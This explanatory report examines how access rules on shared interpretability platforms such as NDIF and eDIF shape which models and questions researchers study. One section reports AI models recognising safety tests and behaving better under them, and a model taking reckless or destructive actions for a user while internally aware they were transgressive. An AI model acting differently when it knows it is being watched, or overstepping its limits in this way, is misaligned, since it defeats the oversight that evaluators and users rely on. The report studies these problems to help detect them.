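# How access rules for shared interpretability platforms shape what gets researched

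## What are model internals, and what counts as an access rule?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most of this work concerns large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the largest models do not fit on the computers that most university groups own. Some researchers therefore use shared platforms, computing services that let many groups study the internals of the same hosted models. Examples include the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF.

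The operators of a shared interpretability platform have to decide who may use it, which models it offers and how long an experiment may run. Astronomers have long faced a similar problem, with committees allotting nights on large telescopes. The question is whether these rules also influence what researchers choose to study, especially in research on the risks of AI.

### One small experiment

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists in sequence. How each layer changes the numbers depends on the model's weights, the billions of values that are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is the list the model computes for one token at one layer, and it changes with the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final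 list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. The model's internals are its weights and activations.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an experiment on model internals. It uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In the first of three runs, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the software saves the activations. The second run confirms that the model answers "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt. In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the software replaces the activation for the last piece of "Colosseum" with the one saved for "Tower". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model now answers "Paris".

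A deliberate change like this is an intervention, and researchers call this one activation patching. Lincroft and colleagues also projected the "Tower" activation into the model's vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at layer 20, and found that "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. This reading shows that the activation holds information about the place, but only the swap shows that the model uses that information.

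This result shows only that the swapped activation was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. Other parts of the model may hold the same information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) separates two tests that beginners tend to confuse. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to produce it. Copying in the other direction, to break the behaviour, tests whether they are necessary. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, breaking one changes nothing, although both matter. The result also depends on the prompts. A swap from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find where the model keeps track of the language, but would reveal little about landmarks.

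Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many layers, token positions and pairs of prompts. Llama-3.1-405B, a larger model in the same family, has 126 layers, so testing each layer at ten token positions takes 1,260 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. An experiment that is trivial as a demonstration can require a large request for computing time when researchers use it to support a general claim.

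Other methods need the same kind of access. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern in which researchers insert their own code between the model's computing steps. The code may read or change activations, edit the weights, or train a second network such as a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that people can more easily interpret. An ordinary chat service returns only text and allows none of this. The definition of mechanistic interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the work engage with internals and use interventions to support claims about cause and effect.

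### Why a large model needs many GPUs

To run at full speed, a model's weights have to sit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The space they take up follows from a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight. At the common precision of 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB. The high-end GPUs that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use as a reference hold 80 GB each, so the weights alone require eleven of them. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, which fits on two.

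Each experiment in progress also needs memory for its activations, and methods that trace effects backwards through the model need more. An operator can halve the memory for the weights to 405 GB by storing each weight in 1 byte, but this rounds the numbers the researcher wants to study. Someone also has to split the model across several machines and make the experimental code work with the split. NDIF describes the resources for such work as impractical for single institutions, partly because the infrastructure differs from what companies use to serve models commercially.

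At a conventional supercomputing centre, each group loads its own copy of the model onto its own reserved machines. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and safely runs several users' experiments on it at the same time, which is called co-tenancy. This spreads the cost over many users, but it also makes them all dependent on which models the operator chooses to load.

### Six kinds of access rule

An access rule determines who may use a shared facility, for what purpose, how much, in what order, and on what terms of release. There are six kinds of access rule. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each, based on the Colosseum experiment.

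| Kind of rule | What it settles | A possible effect on the Colosseum experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may have an account or apply for time | A researcher with no university post cannot log in |
| Model menu and permitted operations | Which models the platform keeps available, and what users may do to them | Users may read activations but not overwrite them |
| Proposal review | Which projects reviewers approve in advance | Reviewers think the field already understands how models recall landmarks |
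| Quotas and queue order | How much computing each user gets, and whose jobs run first | The single swap runs, but the sweep of 1,260 exceeds the limit |
| Topic priorities | Which subjects receive reserved or preferred capacity | Projects on deception go first, and landmarks wait |
| Data release | When and in what form results, code or saved activations become public | The group must release its activations before it has finished analysing them |

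Operators often combine access rules. For example, a block of GPU time reserved for safety projects is a topic priority, but it usually comes with its own quota and review.

An access rule doesn't have to be intended to steer research. PatchLens, a teaching tool that runs on NDIF, lets users patch only one layer and one position at a time. Its designers turned down a request for patching at several places to keep the idea clear for beginners. That limit is reasonable for a classroom, but on a research platform it would exclude the experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda call confirmatory, in which researchers patch many components at once to check that they have found all those involved. The price of GPUs and the difficulty of programming them also shape research, but they fall outside the definition because they are conditions that a platform works under.

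### Selection and anticipation

A field's research agenda is how it divides its effort among questions, methods and models. Access rules can change this agenda in two ways. The first is selection, in which the facility rejects a project that researchers propose. The second is anticipation, in which researchers never propose the project because they expect a refusal or know that the facility could not run it.

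The difference matters for anyone who wants to measure the effect of a rule. Suppose 100 groups want time on a platform. Forty want to look for hidden goals in its largest model, which takes long sweeps, and sixty want to study how the model recalls facts, which takes short ones. The platform has a time limit, and thirty of the forty groups do not apply because they conclude that their sweeps will not fit. The operator receives 70 proposals, ten on hidden goals and sixty on facts, and its reviewers accept half of each kind. Five of the 35 accepted projects, or 14%, are on hidden goals, although 40% of the groups wanted to work on them. The list of accepted projects would look the same if only ten groups had wanted to study hidden goals.

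In this example, rejected proposals would show that the reviewers treated both subjects alike. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) notes that access to rejected grant proposals is frequently restricted, and that some studies of peer review are statistically flawed because they analyse only accepted ones. But even a complete archive of proposals would miss the thirty groups that never applied. Finding them requires asking researchers what they gave up, or comparing what they propose before and after a rule changes. If a platform has no proposal stage, there may be no record at all, since researchers have no way to request a model that it doesn't offer.

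The closest evidence of anticipation comes from research funding, so applying it to AI platforms is an inference. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) sorts scientists' responses into four groups: trying to change the resource environment, seeking resources in new ways, using existing resources differently, and adapting the content of the research. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) describes how the last response could arise in a US National Science Foundation trial in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. A bonus for good reviewing gave reviewers a reason not to support a risky proposal if they thought the rest of the group would disagree, and applicants would respond by submitting more conservative proposals. This argument is based on incentives and does not include a count of the risky proposals that were never submitted.

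Two findings suggest that access rules don't explain every gap in what gets researched. First, scientists avoid risk for reasons of their own. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a 2024 analysis by Gross and Bergstrom of the pressures researchers put on one another, in which they play safe to be sure of having something to show. Second, the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* summarises a study by the economist Kyle Myers of calls for research on new topics at the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists responded much more readily when a call was close to their existing work, and the cost of getting them to change direction was high. A rule on an AI platform may likewise do more to shift researchers between neighbouring questions than to draw them from distant ones.

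One observation from an AI platform points the same way. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students studied Llama-3.1-8B on NDIF. Several doubted that the technique applied to their own questions, because they had a chat assistant in mind and the workshop used a base model, trained only to continue text. Thirteen students in one workshop are weak evidence, but their doubts illustrate how users can experience a mismatch between the models a platform offers and the questions they want to study.

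### Which research is safety-relevant?

Research is safety-relevant if its result could change how people judge or reduce the risks of an AI system. This depends on the research question, not the technique. Moving "Paris" into a sentence about the Colosseum is not safety-relevant, but the same operation might be if a researcher used it to find out why a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a safety test than when it looks like ordinary use.

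Work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a clear example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a direction associated with being tested, from the model's activations, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8%, as Nanda and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. That difference would matter to a company deciding whether to release a model.

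Later models have made the problem more pressing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated activations into plain text and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. Readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's own report and objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Internals can also change how bad behaviour is interpreted. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's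 goal, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive.

The search for hidden goals is another example. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then asked teams to find out what it was. The teams used different techniques, so the exercise allowed researchers to compare methods that might also detect goals nobody planted.

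Researchers disagree about whether to try to understand small models completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the attempt because future systems will differ from present ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. As evidence of progress, he reports that his group now explains simple behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas a well-known 2022 analysis needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one behaviour of similar complexity. His group trains its models from scratch to be easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less direct.

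Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned away from this goal. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting detectors built on them to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team now prefers problems where it can measure progress on a concrete safety task, though it does not want the ambitious work to stop. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested", so the dispute remains open. Anyone who counts safety-relevant projects on a platform should therefore give two totals, one with the ambitious work and one without. The choice could matter a good deal for a platform that reserves time for safety, because Gao's method requires training new models, and access to finished models helps little with that.

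### What "bias" and "broaden" mean

"Bias" and "broaden" both describe a change in the mix of questions that researchers study, compared with a stated alternative. A rule biases the agenda if it raises the share of some questions at the expense of others. It broadens the agenda if it brings in kinds of questions that would otherwise get little or no attention, rather than just more projects of the same kind. Neither word implies that the operator intended the effect or that the effect is bad. For example, people who support a reserve for safety research want the bias it creates.

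A platform's measured effect on the research agenda depends largely on the alternative it is compared with. In the example of the 100 groups, five projects on hidden goals went ahead. If nobody could have run such sweeps without the platform, the platform broadened the agenda by raising that number from zero to five. If the alternative is the same platform without the time limit, all 100 groups apply and the 35 places go to the two subjects in proportion to demand. Fourteen projects on hidden goals would then have gone ahead, so compared with that alternative, the time limit biased the agenda towards factual recall.

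## How do today's shared platforms decide who can study which model?

Two interpretability platforms, NDIF and eDIF, show how access rules work in practice. Northeastern University runs NDIF as a public service in the United States, with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and hardware at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. eDIF began in 2025 as a six-week pilot at a German university of applied sciences. Both use the same software, and some of their rules follow directly from how it works.

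### How an experiment reaches the model

Researchers write experiments for NDIF in NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. Before the model runs, they open a block of code, give a prompt, and write instructions for what to do with the model's internal values. For the Colosseum experiment, the instructions would be to replace the activation for "Colosseum" at layer 20 with the one for "Tower" and save the final scores. In the current version of NNsight, from November 2026, the same block can run on a small model on a laptop or, with the setting `remote=True`, on a much larger one at NDIF.

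In the original design, the library turned these instructions into an intervention graph and sent that to the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues treat a model as a graph with two kinds of node, values (V) and operations (A). An experiment adds values and operations of its own, V′ and A′. Two kinds of arrow then join the experiment to the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′ (these carry a value out of the model and into the experiment)

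setters ⊆ V′ × A (these carry a value from the experiment back into the model)

If the model processes both landmark prompts side by side, a getter reads the activation for "Tower" from layer 20, and a setter feeds it into layer 21 at the position of "Colosseum". The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't change layer 5 using a value that layer 30 hasn't computed yet in the same run.

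The server inserts the experiment's operations among the model's own and runs everything on a copy of the model already in memory. It returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

Keeping the model in memory saves a lot of time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a conventional cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while on NDIF it was negligible. Sending the request to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. The measurements covered only running time, and a long enough queue could cancel the gain.

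In June 2025, NDIF announced a new version of the library that lets users run any code inside the block. According to a guide for the 2026 versions of NNsight, the library now compiles the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. Loops are no longer banned, but code must access layers in the order the model runs them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2. Researchers still send their experiments to the server, where the weights stay.

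### What users may do to a shared model

If users share one copy of a model and one of them halves the weights in layer 20 to see what breaks, everyone else using it at that moment will get results from a damaged model, perhaps without noticing. The design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe therefore gives users no direct access to the weights, and the server accepts only operations on an approved list. Some limit of this kind remained after the move to free-form code. The contents list of NDIF's technical documentation from January 2026 includes a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote runs.

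Users can still find out what different weights would do. Much of the work in a layer consists of multiplying an input x by a table of weights W. To test a change ΔW, a researcher can leave W alone and correct the output:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The server computes Wx and the experiment adds ΔWx, so the later layers receive what the edited model would have given them, apart from rounding. The change affects only that user's run. The library also has a function for lasting edits, and the examples in NDIF's *nnsight* show that it leaves the original model unchanged. Users have been able to run training loops on the server since August 2024, according to NNsight's *Changelog* (2024). They can use these loops for LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small ΔW made from two narrow tables of numbers.

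Reading activations, overwriting them, tracing effects backwards and training small add-on networks cover most of what interpretability researchers do. The main gap is full retraining. Storing a change (ΔW) to every weight of a 405-billion-parameter model takes as much memory as the model itself, and training it takes several times more, so a group that needs full retraining also needs its own copy of the model. This could affect safety research that starts by training a model to misbehave, as in the exercise with the planted hidden goal. LoRA may be enough for some of these studies, but a group that considers a small add-on too artificial would have to train its model elsewhere.

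Anthropic solved the sharing problem differently in Garçon, an internal tool from 2021. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who develop NDIF and are not describing their own tool here, Garçon let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. That code could interfere with another person's experiment, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. Ten people studying a 405-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter would need 8,100 GB of weights, compared with 810 GB for one shared copy. A company with plenty of GPUs can let its staff run any code this way, but a public platform with few GPUs has to restrict what users do in order to serve many of them.

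A third system, Petals, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers and runs the researcher's code on the researcher's own machine. Users can therefore share the model safely without an approved list of operations. Interventions are slow, however, because each one sends activations to the researcher and back. In the NDIF team's tests, Petals matched NDIF's speed when running the model without interventions, but was much slower at activation patching.

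### Who may have an account

NDIF's own pages differ on who has access. NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free API key, the code that identifies a user to the server, and says, "All models are open for public use." But the FAQ in NDIF's *The Fabric* reserves the NSF-funded computers for educational and research users "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator". The *Remote Execution* guide for lmprobe, an independent tool that can send work to NDIF, warns that NDIF "currently restricts access to US-based users".

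The version that includes the collaborator route is the most credible because it comes from the operator and is the only one of NDIF's two statements that addresses who qualifies. It also fits the sign-up page if "open for public use" means that account holders need no further approval for a particular model. The lmprobe guide leaves out the collaborator route, and its developers say they have not fully tested remote use. However, NDIF states its rule in the future tense (the resources "will be available"), so it may not check affiliation at sign-up yet.

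We can only infer how much this rule affects research. It contains nothing about topics, but it could still favour some over others. A researcher in Nairobi who wants to study how Llama represents Swahili would need an American partner interested in Swahili, while someone studying a topic already popular in the United States would find a partner more easily.

The restriction applies only to the hardware. NNsight is available worldwide, and NDIF also publishes its server software, which has been installable from PyPI, the main index of Python packages, since January 2026 (PyPI, 2026). Any group with enough GPUs can set up its own platform.

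Other publicly funded computers also restrict access by country. The UK Sovereign AI Unit's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* offered time on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, to applicants who would be based in the UK for the whole project. An independent panel judged whether each project matched a priority area and was ambitious enough. Applicants had to have used GPUs for advanced AI research before, and to show that they lacked computing power, not expertise. Ordinary NDIF users face no such review. NDIF mainly checks where a researcher or a collaborator works, and those who qualify can study any topic the available models allow.

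### Which model is in memory

The June 2026 version of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists four models, all open-weight. Llama 3.1 70B and 8B are "hot", while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 are "warm". In the usual computing sense, a hot model is loaded and ready, and a warm one has to move into GPU memory first. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

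The selection of models can change. Another version of NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, features two smaller language models and an image generator alongside Llama 405B. NDIF also offers there to load models on demand, including checkpoints, saved versions from different stages of training. This could help the groups that need to retrain a model, if NDIF agrees to host models they have trained elsewhere.

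Even so, the hardware limits how many large models can be ready at once. The same June 2026 page lists one NDIF node (server) with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40 GPUs each. NDIF confirms both GPU types elsewhere, but the counts come only from a single copy of that page. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the H200 node has 1,128 GB. The table shows what fits.

| Models loaded on the H200 node | Memory for weights | Memory left for experiments |
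|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B at 2 bytes per parameter | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 at 1 byte per parameter | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| Both of the above | 1,481 GB | None: 353 GB too large |
| Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, both at 1 byte | 1,076 GB | 52 GB |

Either model fits on the node alone, but the two do not fit together at these precisions. Storing each of Llama's weights in 1 byte makes room for both, but it leaves only 52 GB for all users' activations, and people studying Llama have to work with rounded weights.

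Whoever decides which model to load also allocates research time. Suppose users want to run 300 experiments on Llama 405B and 100 on DeepSeek-R1 in a given week. If the operator could divide the node's time in proportion to demand, DeepSeek-R1 would get a quarter of it. If the operator keeps the more popular model loaded, DeepSeek-R1 gets nothing. Switching between them on demand gives DeepSeek-R1 a share somewhere in between, depending on how long loading takes and whose experiments have to wait.

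DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B suit different questions. With DeepSeek-R1, researchers can compare the reasoning a model writes down with what it computes internally, which matters to anyone who hopes to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. The version of Llama 405B on the list is a base model, which is more useful for studying what a very large model learns before it is trained as an assistant. Choosing to load one of them gives priority to one set of questions, even though no reviewer has compared any proposals.

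Smaller models are much easier to host. Each of the six smaller nodes has four 48 GB A40s, for a total of 192 GB. One node can hold the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose weights need 140 GB, and the 8-billion-parameter version needs only 16 GB. NDIF could keep both loaded permanently without using the H200 node. A researcher in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose a 70-billion-parameter model over a 405-billion-parameter one, regardless of the research question.

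The list of available models also affects which behaviours people can study. All three Llama models on the June 2026 list are base models, but many safety questions concern assistants, such as why they refuse some requests, whether they flatter users, and how they behave when they recognise a test. The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, is the only one that answers like an assistant, and it dates from January 2025. Loading other models on demand could solve this problem if it is quick and NDIF agrees to load the models researchers request.

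### From applications to a queue

NDIF once restricted access to its largest model, Llama 405B. In December 2024, it invited researchers to apply by the end of the month for a pilot programme that offered free access to the model in return for testing the system. An undated copy of NDIF's home page on the grants site Granted AI invites applications to a pilot for "expanded remote model access". By June 2026, the home page listed the model as available to anyone with a free account.

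When the model is open to everyone, researchers no longer need a selector's approval, but capacity is still scarce, so their jobs may have to wait. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) describes a display that shows whether each job is queued, running or completed, and how long it has spent at each stage. Users can also check whether a particular model is running before they submit a job.

Researchers cannot easily learn how much they may run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that NDIF tracks and authorises each person's usage to keep the allocation fair, but NDIF's sign-up page and list of common questions give no figure for a personal limit. Someone planning the sweep of 1,260 patched runs cannot tell from these pages whether it will go through. A cautious researcher might settle for a smaller experiment even though the platform would have allowed the full sweep. Publishing the current limit would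 remove that uncertainty.

NDIF has also made its models available to people who do not program. Workbench, a browser tool that entered public testing in October 2025, lets them run experiments on models as large as Llama 405B, though its designers choose which experiments are available.

### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a platform chose its users. The team set up NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences as part of a master's programme and ran a trial from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They advertised the trial, which was free, by email and on Discord, a chat service popular with interpretability researchers.

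Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the team chose sixteen, from seven countries: Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Applicants needed an affiliation in Europe, a clear focus on mechanistic interpretability, and the motivation to use the platform. The team also looked for expertise and an explicit need for heavy computing. Whether the proposed experiments would run on the hardware played "a decisive role" in the selection.

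The criteria do not mention any preferred topic, but the last one could still rule some out. The server had eight 48 GB GPUs, or 384 GB in total, while Llama 405B needs 405 GB even at 1 byte per parameter. Any proposal that depended on a model of that size would have failed, however important the question. The expertise requirement may also have favoured established methods, since applicants can most easily demonstrate experience with techniques that already exist. Heithoff and colleagues don't break down the thirteen rejections by reason or topic, so it is unclear whether either effect occurred in the pilot.

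The platform offered three main models. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, used one GPU. The other two were Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on text from R1. The version with 8 billion parameters used two GPUs, and the one with 70 billion used five. Together the three models filled all eight GPUs, so adding another meant removing one, which the team did when experiments required it.

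This arrangement used memory inefficiently. Two models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 occupied one of the platform's eight 48 GB GPUs, although it runs on an ordinary laptop and its weights need only about a quarter of a gigabyte at 2 bytes per parameter. The weights of all three models come to roughly 157 GB, or about 40% of the server's memory. Experiments need part of the remainder, but Heithoff and colleagues report a noticeable gap between the server's nominal capacity and what they could use.

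The pilot ran experiments in the order they arrived. Traffic was light at first and rose to more than 700 requests on one day near the end. If each of the 1,260 runs in the Colosseum sweep were a separate request, the sweep would equal almost two days of the pilot's peak traffic. Under a first-come, first-served rule, later users would have to wait for it unless its author had split it into smaller batches. Sixteen people can probably settle such conflicts by talking, but thousands of users on a public platform cannot.

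Activation patching and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, were among the methods participants used most. Although they were selected partly because they needed heavy computing, they surprisingly worked mainly with GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally with the largest one. They may have been developing their methods on small models first, as is common, and six weeks would have left little time to move on to larger ones. Crashes, which sometimes happened when a model was spread over several GPUs, could also have put them off. The usage figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a platform can offer a large model without many people studying it.

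Participants rated the platform 4.2 out of 5 on average for ease of learning and use, and 4.0 for intuitiveness. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Everyone who answered wanted access to continue. This feedback is limited evidence because, as Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge, few participants gave any. The published percentages would fit as few as six respondents, and people who had lost interest were also less likely to reply.

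The complaints are more informative because they show which kinds of research the platform made difficult. Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, models sometimes froze, and jobs broke off without restarting. Many applicants had planned to train or evaluate sparse autoencoders, but the platform had no built-in support for training them remotely. To train them on their own machines, researchers would have to download the activations. The 8-billion-parameter model represents each token at each layer with 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes at 2 bytes each. Activations from a single layer for 100 million tokens, a modest amount for training a sparse autoencoder, come to 819 GB. A patching experiment may need to send back only a few scores. On a slow connection, patching was therefore easier than training sparse autoencoders, although no rule mentioned either.

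Users asked for newer, compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and for larger and more varied ones. They also wanted to switch between models within a session, which would make it easier to test whether a finding holds for more than one model. All of them gave the highest rating to the potential of no-code tools for bringing in students and people from other fields, but some worried that such tools would hide too much of the method for others to check the results.

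A separate test showed why a shared platform cannot simply move to an existing supercomputer. A partner university in Erlangen gave the team access to eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each. The total of 1,536 GB was enough in theory to hold the weights of both Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 at precisions too large for NDIF's H200 node. But the computing centre had written its rules for researchers who run a job and leave. It allocated its machines for fixed periods, whereas a shared platform has to keep its models loaded at all times. It also did not allow the container software that NDIF's system relies on, so the team had to rebuild part of the system. They got the core working and hosted one further model there, Llama 4 Maverick, but did not attempt a full service.

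As of August 2025, the Ansbach server was to stay open to selected pilot users, and the team was negotiating for a cluster of H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University. Heithoff and colleagues expected a larger platform to need stricter rules. They planned user roles and quotas, and considered either reserved time slots or a GPU allowance for each user. A reserved slot would let a group run one long sweep without interruption, while a steady allowance would suit people who use each result to decide what to try next. The team also wanted to host smaller European models that are otherwise hard to get, including Teuken, from a German research institute. This would let researchers study questions they couldn't study with American and Chinese models alone.

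### Public services that do not share internals

Other public computing services for AI researchers offer only part of what NDIF offers. Jetstream, an American research cloud, hosts language models that users can reach through a chat page or from their own programs. Jetstream's *Access the Inference Service APIs* explains that users of the chat page log in with an account from ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on many US research computers, and then create a personal key. The service runs on vLLM and SGLang, two programs for generating text quickly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that vLLM by itself gives users only a model's output. NNsight can now work with vLLM, so a service like this could in principle let users access a model's internals, but its operator would have to decide which operations were safe.

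Unlike NDIF, Isambard-AI provides only the machines, and each research group brings its own model and software. A successful applicant can retrain a model completely or choose one that no shared platform offers, but has to do the engineering that NDIF does for its users. This favours groups with technical staff, as does the British call's explicit request for previous GPU experience. A small group without an engineer is better off on a shared platform, provided the platform has the right model loaded.

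## Does limited access already show in what interpretability researchers study?

The main evidence is a count, by the team that runs NDIF, of the models used in 184 interpretability papers. Most researchers were still working on weak models after much stronger ones had become free to download. The count describes research up to 2024 fairly well, but it doesn't show why researchers chose those models.

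### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability by Ferrando and colleagues. They dropped works from before 2019 and works without experiments, such as surveys and tutorials. They also dropped papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models that don't use the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

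For each remaining paper, the team took the largest open-weight model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The team used two public leaderboards and averaged the scores when a model appeared on both. A few models, mostly relatives of an older one called BERT, appeared on neither, so they estimated those scores from models of similar size.

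Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, and only a small number studied models that scored 70% or more. In 2019–2020, the median openly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The scoring overstates how much work is done on large models, because a paper that did nearly all its work on GPT-2 and ran a single check on a 70-billion-parameter model counts as a study of the larger one. Leaving out closed models has the opposite effect, because it removes the work that companies do on their own systems, which are often very large. The starting list may also tilt the sample toward small models, because a review tends to cite the papers that introduced a technique, and researchers often try new techniques on small models.

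In a later conference abstract, NDIF still calls the 184 studies "recent" and sums up the result as a 40% gap in MMLU performance between commonly analysed models and frontier systems. But the survey dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover papers from 2025 or 2026.

### What researchers have used since

There seems to be no equivalent count for interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026. The nearest is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models that a language model extracted from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most studied families of language models. But the catalogue covers every kind of finding about a model, and the family name doesn't tell us a model's size, since Llama 3.1 alone ranges from 8 to 405 billion parameters. The catalogue also draws only on the roughly 15% of papers that a scoring system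 ranked most relevant.

Individual papers show that small models remain in common use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and each analysis took about two GPU-hours or less per model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a single 48 GB GPU. These examples don't show what share of interpretability research uses small models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that much of the research uses simplified tasks and small models, but it doesn't give a share either.

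Some groups work with very large models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* how it collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To do this, its engineers had to modify the software that runs the model.

The largest open models have kept growing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the model's weights are now public. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 GB, more than the total memory of the H200 node on NDIF's June 2026 list. A free account on a platform of that size is therefore not enough to study the largest open model.

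### Is access the reason?

Because many researchers kept using weak models after stronger ones were available, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that the gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers". On their project page, they add that many researchers can already get the weights of Llama 405B, and that the obstacles are the computing power and technical skill needed to run it.

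The 40% threshold is a poor test of that idea because small models can pass it. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60% by its developer's figures, and its weights fit on one ordinary research GPU. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say the difficulty rises sharply above 70 billion parameters. A researcher who used a model scoring under 40% in 2024 was therefore working far below the point where a platform like NDIF becomes necessary. Some groups may have lacked even one good GPU, but many could probably have used a stronger model and chose not to.

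The threshold would also make a repeat of the survey misleading. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both score well above 40%, so the 2026 papers on letter counting and sparse autoencoders would no longer count as studies of weak models. The share of papers counted as studying weak models could therefore fall sharply even if no group gained access to a bigger machine.

There is better evidence that access to weights affects research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and more than 130 that used closed ones. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Part of the contrast arises because CSET chose the first group for its use of weights, but the narrow range of work on closed models is informative by itself. Similarly, most of the findings in *Modelpedia* that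 rest on interventions or direct observation come from open models. Both results compare having the weights with not having them, so they don't show what happens when researchers can download a model but can't run it.

At least four other explanations could account for the use of small models.

**Small models are enough for many questions, and sometimes better.** *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, in five Pythia models. The study required knowing how often each word appeared in the training data, which is public for Pythia. Meta has not released the training data for Llama 405B, so the same study would be impossible on that model even with unlimited GPU time. Pythia also comes in versions trained from different random starting points. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*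 (2025) recommends using such versions to check whether a result is specific to one training run.

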